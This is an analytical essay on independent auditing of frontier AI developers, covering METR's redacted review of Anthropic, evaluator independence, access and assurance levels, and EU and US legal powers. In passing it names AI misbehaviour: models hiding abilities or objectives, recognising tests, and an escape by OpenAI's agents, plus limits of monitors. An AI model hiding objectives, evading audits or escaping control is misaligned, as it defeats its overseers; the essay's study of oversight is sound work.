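The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader would probably have imagined a figure such as 1.3 or 1.5, well below the threshold, and could not have learned that Anthropic thought it plausible the figure had already passed two. METR discovered this by comparing two documents, and testing Claude could not have revealed it, however much access the testers had to its weights.

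In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, in a personal capacity, went further and judged from the public assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold in a securities filing a few days earlier.

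### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

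Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This reason for secrecy is better than the ones voting-machine vendors usually had, because a rival could copy Anthropic's research methods. People who fear that AI is advancing too quickly also have a reason to want those methods kept secret. But the argument is weaker for measurements, because a rival gains little from learning how much a company's research has sped up unless the figure also reveals how the company did it.

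According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that could stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of computing power to run all the new experiments. He understands METR's public conclusion to be that no bottleneck it saw would prevent further acceleration. This may be the most important claim for predicting what happens next, and readers can't check the reasoning behind it.

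METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The Berkeley team used numbered markers in a similar way for Sequoia's source code, but readers of the team's report could still see what each flaw was and what an attacker could do with it. METR's readers often learn only that a certain kind of evidence exists and which conclusion it supported.

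Readers have to trust that METR described the redacted evidence fairly and that Anthropic supplied accurate data. They also have to trust METR's interpretation, which is harder because METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR's own team was not unanimous. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

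A neutral person could have checked whether each redaction was necessary. In New Jersey, Sequoia had to persuade a judge before it could keep parts of Appel's report secret, but Anthropic could make its redactions without persuading anyone. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report, which would let elected officials check the evidence without showing it to competitors.

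### Can the evaluators be independent?

Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The essay appeared in mid-September, before Anthropic announced the terms, but none of these objections depends on them.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with people from AI laboratories. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client company would normally have to withdraw from its audit. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the same rules.

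Evaluators who know the companies well may also ask better questions, and most people with the right skills have worked with at least one leading developer. The bias remains, but a company could reduce it by having several unrelated evaluators. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company. OpenAI's protocols require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and they provide for cooling-off periods.

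Money is less of a problem than it was for the voting laboratories. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either. Both still rely on the companies for computing. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs. METR says several developers have also given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

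Access creates a stronger dependence than funding does, because only Anthropic can let METR examine its unreleased models. Without that access, METR could not do some of its most important work. Evaluators who know this may soften a criticism without being asked, and nobody outside could tell.

METR's record counts against the suspicion that it has done so. In May 2026 METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and Anthropic still let METR in that summer. In November METR published the 1.97 figure and said how much evidence was missing. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. These are good signs, but METR has so far mostly agreed with Anthropic on the main question, whether the risk is low. A finding that Anthropic should stop using a model would be a harder test.

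If Anthropic ended the arrangement after such a finding, METR could say so publicly, and customers, investors and politicians might react. That is currently the main penalty a company faces for breaking its promise. It puts some pressure on companies, since NPR and Mowshowitz both noticed when OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. But OpenAI had still not offered employee-level access by the end of November.

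Team size limits how much evaluators can check, even when the company cooperates fully. Six evaluators who each read 50 records of agents' work a day would read 24,000 in 80 working days. If these were a random sample and none showed any misbehaviour, the 3/n rule would put the true rate below one in 8,000. A company whose agents produced a million records a day could still have up to 125 bad ones daily. The evaluators can use AI to search many more records, but then they need to know how much misbehaviour the search misses.

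Outside evaluators working inside a company can also use their time better by choosing what to look at. METR needed only a few people to find new vulnerabilities in two companies' monitoring systems. As with voting machines, a small team can show that a system is weak much more easily than it can show that nothing is wrong.

Another objection is that access alone is not enough. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, also wants evaluators to have expertise and tests that others can repeat. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks outside investigators should work like scientists and publish as much evidence as they can, so that readers can judge for themselves.

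She gives three reasons. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which competitors find hard to share in private. Scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate over standards. The public could tell a thorough evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

Cotra considers METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident a fair success by this standard. Although METR did not publish its prompts or code, she thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. The November assessment fell far short of this standard. The Hugging Face incident was already public and concerned a failure that OpenAI had to explain, whereas the November assessment dealt with Anthropic's research methods. Deeper access may therefore produce less public evidence, because evaluators who see more confidential information have to redact more.

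The risk of attacks on evaluators gives companies another reason to limit what evaluators take away with them. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models, and that other attackers later probed METR's systems. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information. Embedding lowers this risk because evaluators can leave confidential material on the company's own machines.

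### Bank examiners have legal powers

Amodei's comparison with banking is accurate about where the evaluators work, since American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year round. But the examiners' authority comes from the law, not from the bank's invitation.

A federal examiner may look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination can be a crime. If examiners find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it, fine the bank, and remove the managers responsible. A bank can't end the examinations because it dislikes the findings, and it doesn't approve the examiners.

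None of this applies to the AI evaluators. Anthropic could decline METR's requests for data, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. No evaluator can compel an employee to talk or stop a company from using a model. An employee who misled METR might break a company rule, but would not be obstructing a federal examination.

The AI arrangements are better for the public than bank examination in one respect, because METR can publish its conclusions and say that Anthropic has redacted the evidence. Bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, so a bank's customers may learn of a problem only when the regulator issues a formal order or the bank fails. METR has no power to order a change, so publication is its main means of putting pressure on the company, and heavy redaction weakens that pressure.

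Legal powers don't guarantee a good result either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was or acted forcefully enough on the problems they found. They had access and authority but used them too slowly. METR could be quicker to publish a warning about an AI company, but only the company could decide to act on it.

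## Which level of access supports which claim about an AI system

Reviewers of voting machines learned different things from the finished machine, its source code and the people who ran elections with it. An auditor applying this to AI first has to ask which part of an AI system is closest to source code, since no part corresponds to it exactly.

### What corresponds to source code

Like the binary on a voting machine's chips, a model's weights are complete but unreadable without tools. They are complete because someone who has them and a fairly short program to run them can reproduce the model's response to any input.

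A voting machine's binary is much easier to study than a model's weights. A disassembler translates all of the binary into instructions with fixed meanings, so two researchers could work through 35 kilobytes of the AVC Advantage's program in about two person-weeks. No tool translates weights so completely. Sparse autoencoders pick out some of the features a model uses and miss others. At the researchers' pace, studying a trillion one-byte weights by hand would take more than a million person-years, so auditors depend on automated tools and learn only what those tools can detect.

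Training data, training code and design documents are closer to source code, because people wrote or chose them and the developer built the model from them. An auditor can search them for things that should not be there, as Lamerton and Roger did when they had an AI model look for planted conversations. A document that describes how the model should behave serves much the same purpose as a voting-machine vendor's manuals.

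But nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading these materials. A programmer can tell from source code what a program will do because a compiler follows fixed rules, whereas no one can read a training document and work out how it will change the weights. There is also too much training data to read. If a model was trained on ten trillion words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than 300,000 years to read them all.

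Voting-machine reviewers could learn from source code both what the programmers intended and how the machine would behave. AI auditors need data and documents to learn what the developers intended and the weights to learn how the model will behave, and both answers are less certain. In New Jersey, for example, the experts could search Sequoia's code and establish that no digital signature protected the votes. An AI auditor can't establish in the same way that a model lacks some behaviour. Even if the training data contains no example of the behaviour, the model may still have it, because a model can learn things that no single document contains.

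### What "white-box" leaves out

In software testing, a white-box examiner reads the program's logic. An AI auditor with the weights is more like the Princeton team that copied Diebold's program from a chip and used a disassembler to work out its logic, except that the tools for interpreting weights recover much less. Calling this access "white-box" therefore suggests that the auditor understands more than they do.

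Researchers also disagree about what "white-box" access covers. Casper and colleagues use the term for access to a model's internals and count training data separately, as do Charnock and colleagues. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to the weights, the training data, the training settings and the process that produced the model. In that paper, "grey-box" access covers logs, system prompts and records of the tools a model used, but none of the model's internals. An auditor who has only a company's logs therefore has grey-box access by Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition and outside-the-box access by Casper's.

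Dehghantanha and Homayoun write about investigations after an incident. In their example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs for a malicious prompt or a corrupted document, but it can't examine the model. The developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator who sees only the outputs can do neither. The firm and the developer have different kinds of evidence, which can't be ranked on a single scale from black-box to white-box access. Audit reports would be clearer if they listed each item the auditors had access to.

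### Three levels of access to a model

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Black-box queries to several checkpoints and to a version without refusals, written reasoning, and the ability to switch off filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, token probabilities, and the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, raw scores for every token, fine-tuning with any training goal, and direct tests of the filters |
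| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, statements about internal tests, and details of the safeguards | Tool configurations, settings used when running the model, and a detailed account of how the developer tested it | Breakdown of the datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, and rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

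AL1 includes more than black-box access usually means, and some evaluators have had less than AL1. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days.

The token probabilities in AL2 can save an enormous number of queries. Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely a model is to write one particular dangerous string of ten tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability of one in four. The chance of the whole string is

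(1/4)^10 ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

An auditor who can only read outputs would need about 3.1 million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the string once. An auditor who can also see the model's output probabilities can calculate the string's probability from a single pass through the model. But this works only for strings the auditor thinks to check, and the same instructions can be worded in countless ways.

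Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers. They found no case in which outside evaluators tried white-box access on a closed model. They also argue that one kind of access can't replace another. For example, even someone with the entire training dataset may find it very hard to detect a backdoor through queries. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short test because they give precise results from fewer queries, but extra documents are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them.

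### Four levels of confidence in a company

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors get | What they could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box queries with written reasoning and token scores, some documents, written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
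| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to one or more systems, sample logs, computing records, internal safety arguments, interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
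| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already reach AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if heavy investment started soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

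Charnock and colleagues grade the access an evaluator receives to one model, while Brundage and colleagues grade confidence in the company as a whole. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model might be unable to say anything about the company's other models.

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone examines one part correctly and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen, and reviews of voting systems offer a parallel for each:

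- **Examining only the most visible system.** A company may have internal models with fewer safeguards than its public product. In Ohio, reviewers did not examine the high-speed scanners for absentee ballots.
- **Changes after the audit.** A new tool or a looser filter can make a result out of date. All 17 of California's Diebold counties were running some software that the state had not certified.
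- **Dangerous combinations.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent. An attacker could use ES&S's touchscreen machine to take over the central software that loaded its results.
- **Security in the wrong place.** A company may guard its public service well and its stored weights badly. Georgia relied on safeguards around its voting machines while visitors copied the software at an election office.

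The schemes also treat developer dishonesty differently. Charnock and colleagues list the information a developer should hand over, but their levels do not include ways to check that it is true. The assurance levels, by contrast, rise as auditors rely less on the company's unverified statements. METR's November assessment of Anthropic fits neither scheme well. It included interviews and internal records of the kind that belong to AAL-2, but METR lacked even AL1's black-box query access to the unreleased models.

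### Three claims, level by level

The table takes three claims that a developer might make and shows what each kind of access adds.

| Claim | Access | Evidence it adds | Doubt that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model cannot do X | Black-box | Failed attempts, including some with refusals and filters switched off | A better prompt might work, or the model might be hiding the ability |
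| | Grey-box | The probability of a dangerous answer, and results after limited fine-tuning | Stronger training might bring the ability out |
| | White-box | Results of attacks on the weights and activations | Someone may invent a new attack or give the model better tools |
| | Outside-the-box | Which dangerous material the developer removed from the training data, and its own best test results | Some material may have slipped through, or the model may have worked it out from harmless sources |
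| The model has no hidden objective | Black-box | Behaviour in many conversations, and written reasoning | The trigger may be rare, or the model may recognise a test |
| | Grey-box | How close the model comes to a suspicious answer | The auditor has to know which answers to check |
| | White-box | Internal features that hint at what to investigate | The tools may miss the objective or give false leads |
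| | Outside-the-box | Planted training examples, and records of the model's work inside the company | The objective may have arisen by accident, or the data may be incomplete |
| The company follows its safety rules | Black-box | Whether the public product behaves as the rules require | Auditors can't see what happens inside the company |
| | Grey-box or white-box | Whether safeguards work on the model the auditors received | The company may use other models without those safeguards |
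| | Outside-the-box | Records of decisions, logs, computing records and interviews | The company may withhold records, and staff may be afraid to talk |

The access an auditor needs to support the claim **"the model cannot do X"** depends on who might try to make it do X. If customers can only send prompts, black-box access may be enough. If the developer publishes the weights, or they might be stolen, the auditor also has to fine-tune the model, because Che and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can recover knowledge that prompting can't.

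Even with full access, an auditor can report only that a specific team, using specific methods, failed to make the model do X in a given time. Brundage and colleagues word their example AAL-1 conclusion this way, stating that the evaluation lasted three weeks and used only the developer's interface.

No level of access fully supports the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Reviewers can miss a disguised back door even in readable source code, and an objective in a model's weights is harder to read.

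How much a clean audit should reassure people depends on how often the method finds objectives that exist. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden objective, and d the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p, the probability before the audit that the system has a hidden objective, is 10%. In Anthropic's auditing game, a single AI agent found the planted objective in 13% of attempts. At that rate, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 8.8%. The best set of tools in *AuditBench* found 58% of the planted behaviours, which would lower it to 4.5%. To get below 1%, an audit would have to find more than nine in ten. Nobody knows how well these methods find objectives that arise by accident rather than being planted. An auditor can therefore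 defend a narrower statement, such as "we looked for these objectives, using methods that find planted ones about half the time".

To check a claim that a company follows its safety rules, an auditor needs access to the company's records and staff, and has to be able to choose which records to see. Deeper access to the model hardly helps, just as no examination of a voting machine could have revealed the breach in Coffee County.

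Suppose a company made 40 release decisions in a year and broke its own rules in two of them. An auditor who examines ten decisions chosen at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one violation. If the company chooses the ten, the chance may be zero. An auditor who examines all 40 will find both violations, provided the records are accurate and complete.

### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how they can do this. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission also uses it to judge companies that comply in some other way, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

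Companies that sign the Code must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions: the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the company can't find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. Evaluators must get "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods, but doesn't specify what kind of model access evaluators should have.

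Charnock and colleagues think "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. They treat AL1 as the minimum. But the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under Charnock and colleagues' matching, that would often mean AL2. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists activations and gradients among its examples of adequate access, and full access to these is part of AL3.

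A standard based on current practice also gives companies a reason to limit the access they give. Charnock and colleagues judged white-box access to be beyond the state of the art, partly because no developer had given it to outsiders. If developers keep withholding it, they can keep arguing that the Code doesn't require it.

The Commission has much stronger powers of its own, which its AI Office has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Under the current text of the Act (European Commission, *Article 92*), the office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has requested is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult a board of the member states. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code.

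*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lists what the office can request, including the weights, the computers that host the model and the ability to change the model's internal state during a test. Access may extend to everything the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which would help keep the test questions secret from the company.

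The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company can object to an expert but can't veto one. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent arrangements with developers, so a strict Commission could exclude the evaluators with the most relevant experience.

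The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and it can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

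The known uses of these powers so far are requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. An open letter to European leaders that month urged the EU to move on to evaluations and complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves.

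It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the escape of OpenAI's agents in July fell into a grey area, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. Under the narrower reading, the AI Office could demand the weights of a public product but would have no clear right to examine a more dangerous model used only internally.

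The AI Office is now considering embedded evaluation too. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on how long embedded evaluations should last and what access and publication rights the evaluators should have.

### What California and New York require

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

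New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. The act was due to take effect at the start of 2027. It also relies on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, and doesn't give outside auditors a right to inspect a model.

Both laws therefore concern the claim that a company follows its safety rules, and both let the state seek penalties if it does not. But outsiders must still rely mainly on what the company publishes, its incident reports and employees who come forward. California had more power over voting machines in 2007, because vendors needed the state's approval and Bowen could withdraw it, whereas developers can release an AI model without the state's approval.

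### The case against always demanding the deepest level

More access gives an auditor more to leak or misuse. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to help with a cyberattack, and that a list of weaknesses in the filters would be valuable to criminals. Some of these risks already exist at AL1, which includes a model without refusals. Charnock and colleagues think that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and that secure interfaces and legal agreements can deal with most of the remaining risks. None of the three claims requires giving auditors their own copy of the weights.

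A small developer may struggle to pay several million dollars a year for an AAL-3 audit. Cost is a weaker objection for large companies that release models often. Brundage and colleagues estimate that ten separate AAL-1 audits would cost $3 million to $6 million, about as much as a year of the continuous access in AAL-3.

A regulator that insisted on the deepest level of access every time would leave many models unexamined, because auditors are scarce. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI will take up to 24 person-months. If all 36 people did nothing else, in a year they could complete 18 projects of that size or 144 shorter tests of three person-months each.

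Scarcity is a reason to reserve deep access for models that could do serious harm and for claims that auditors can't check any other way.

People may trust an audit more because the auditors had deep access, even if the auditors could make little use of it. Certification laboratories had the source code of voting machines and still approved systems with serious flaws. In *AuditBench*, one white-box tool made the auditing agent less successful than it was with ordinary chat alone.
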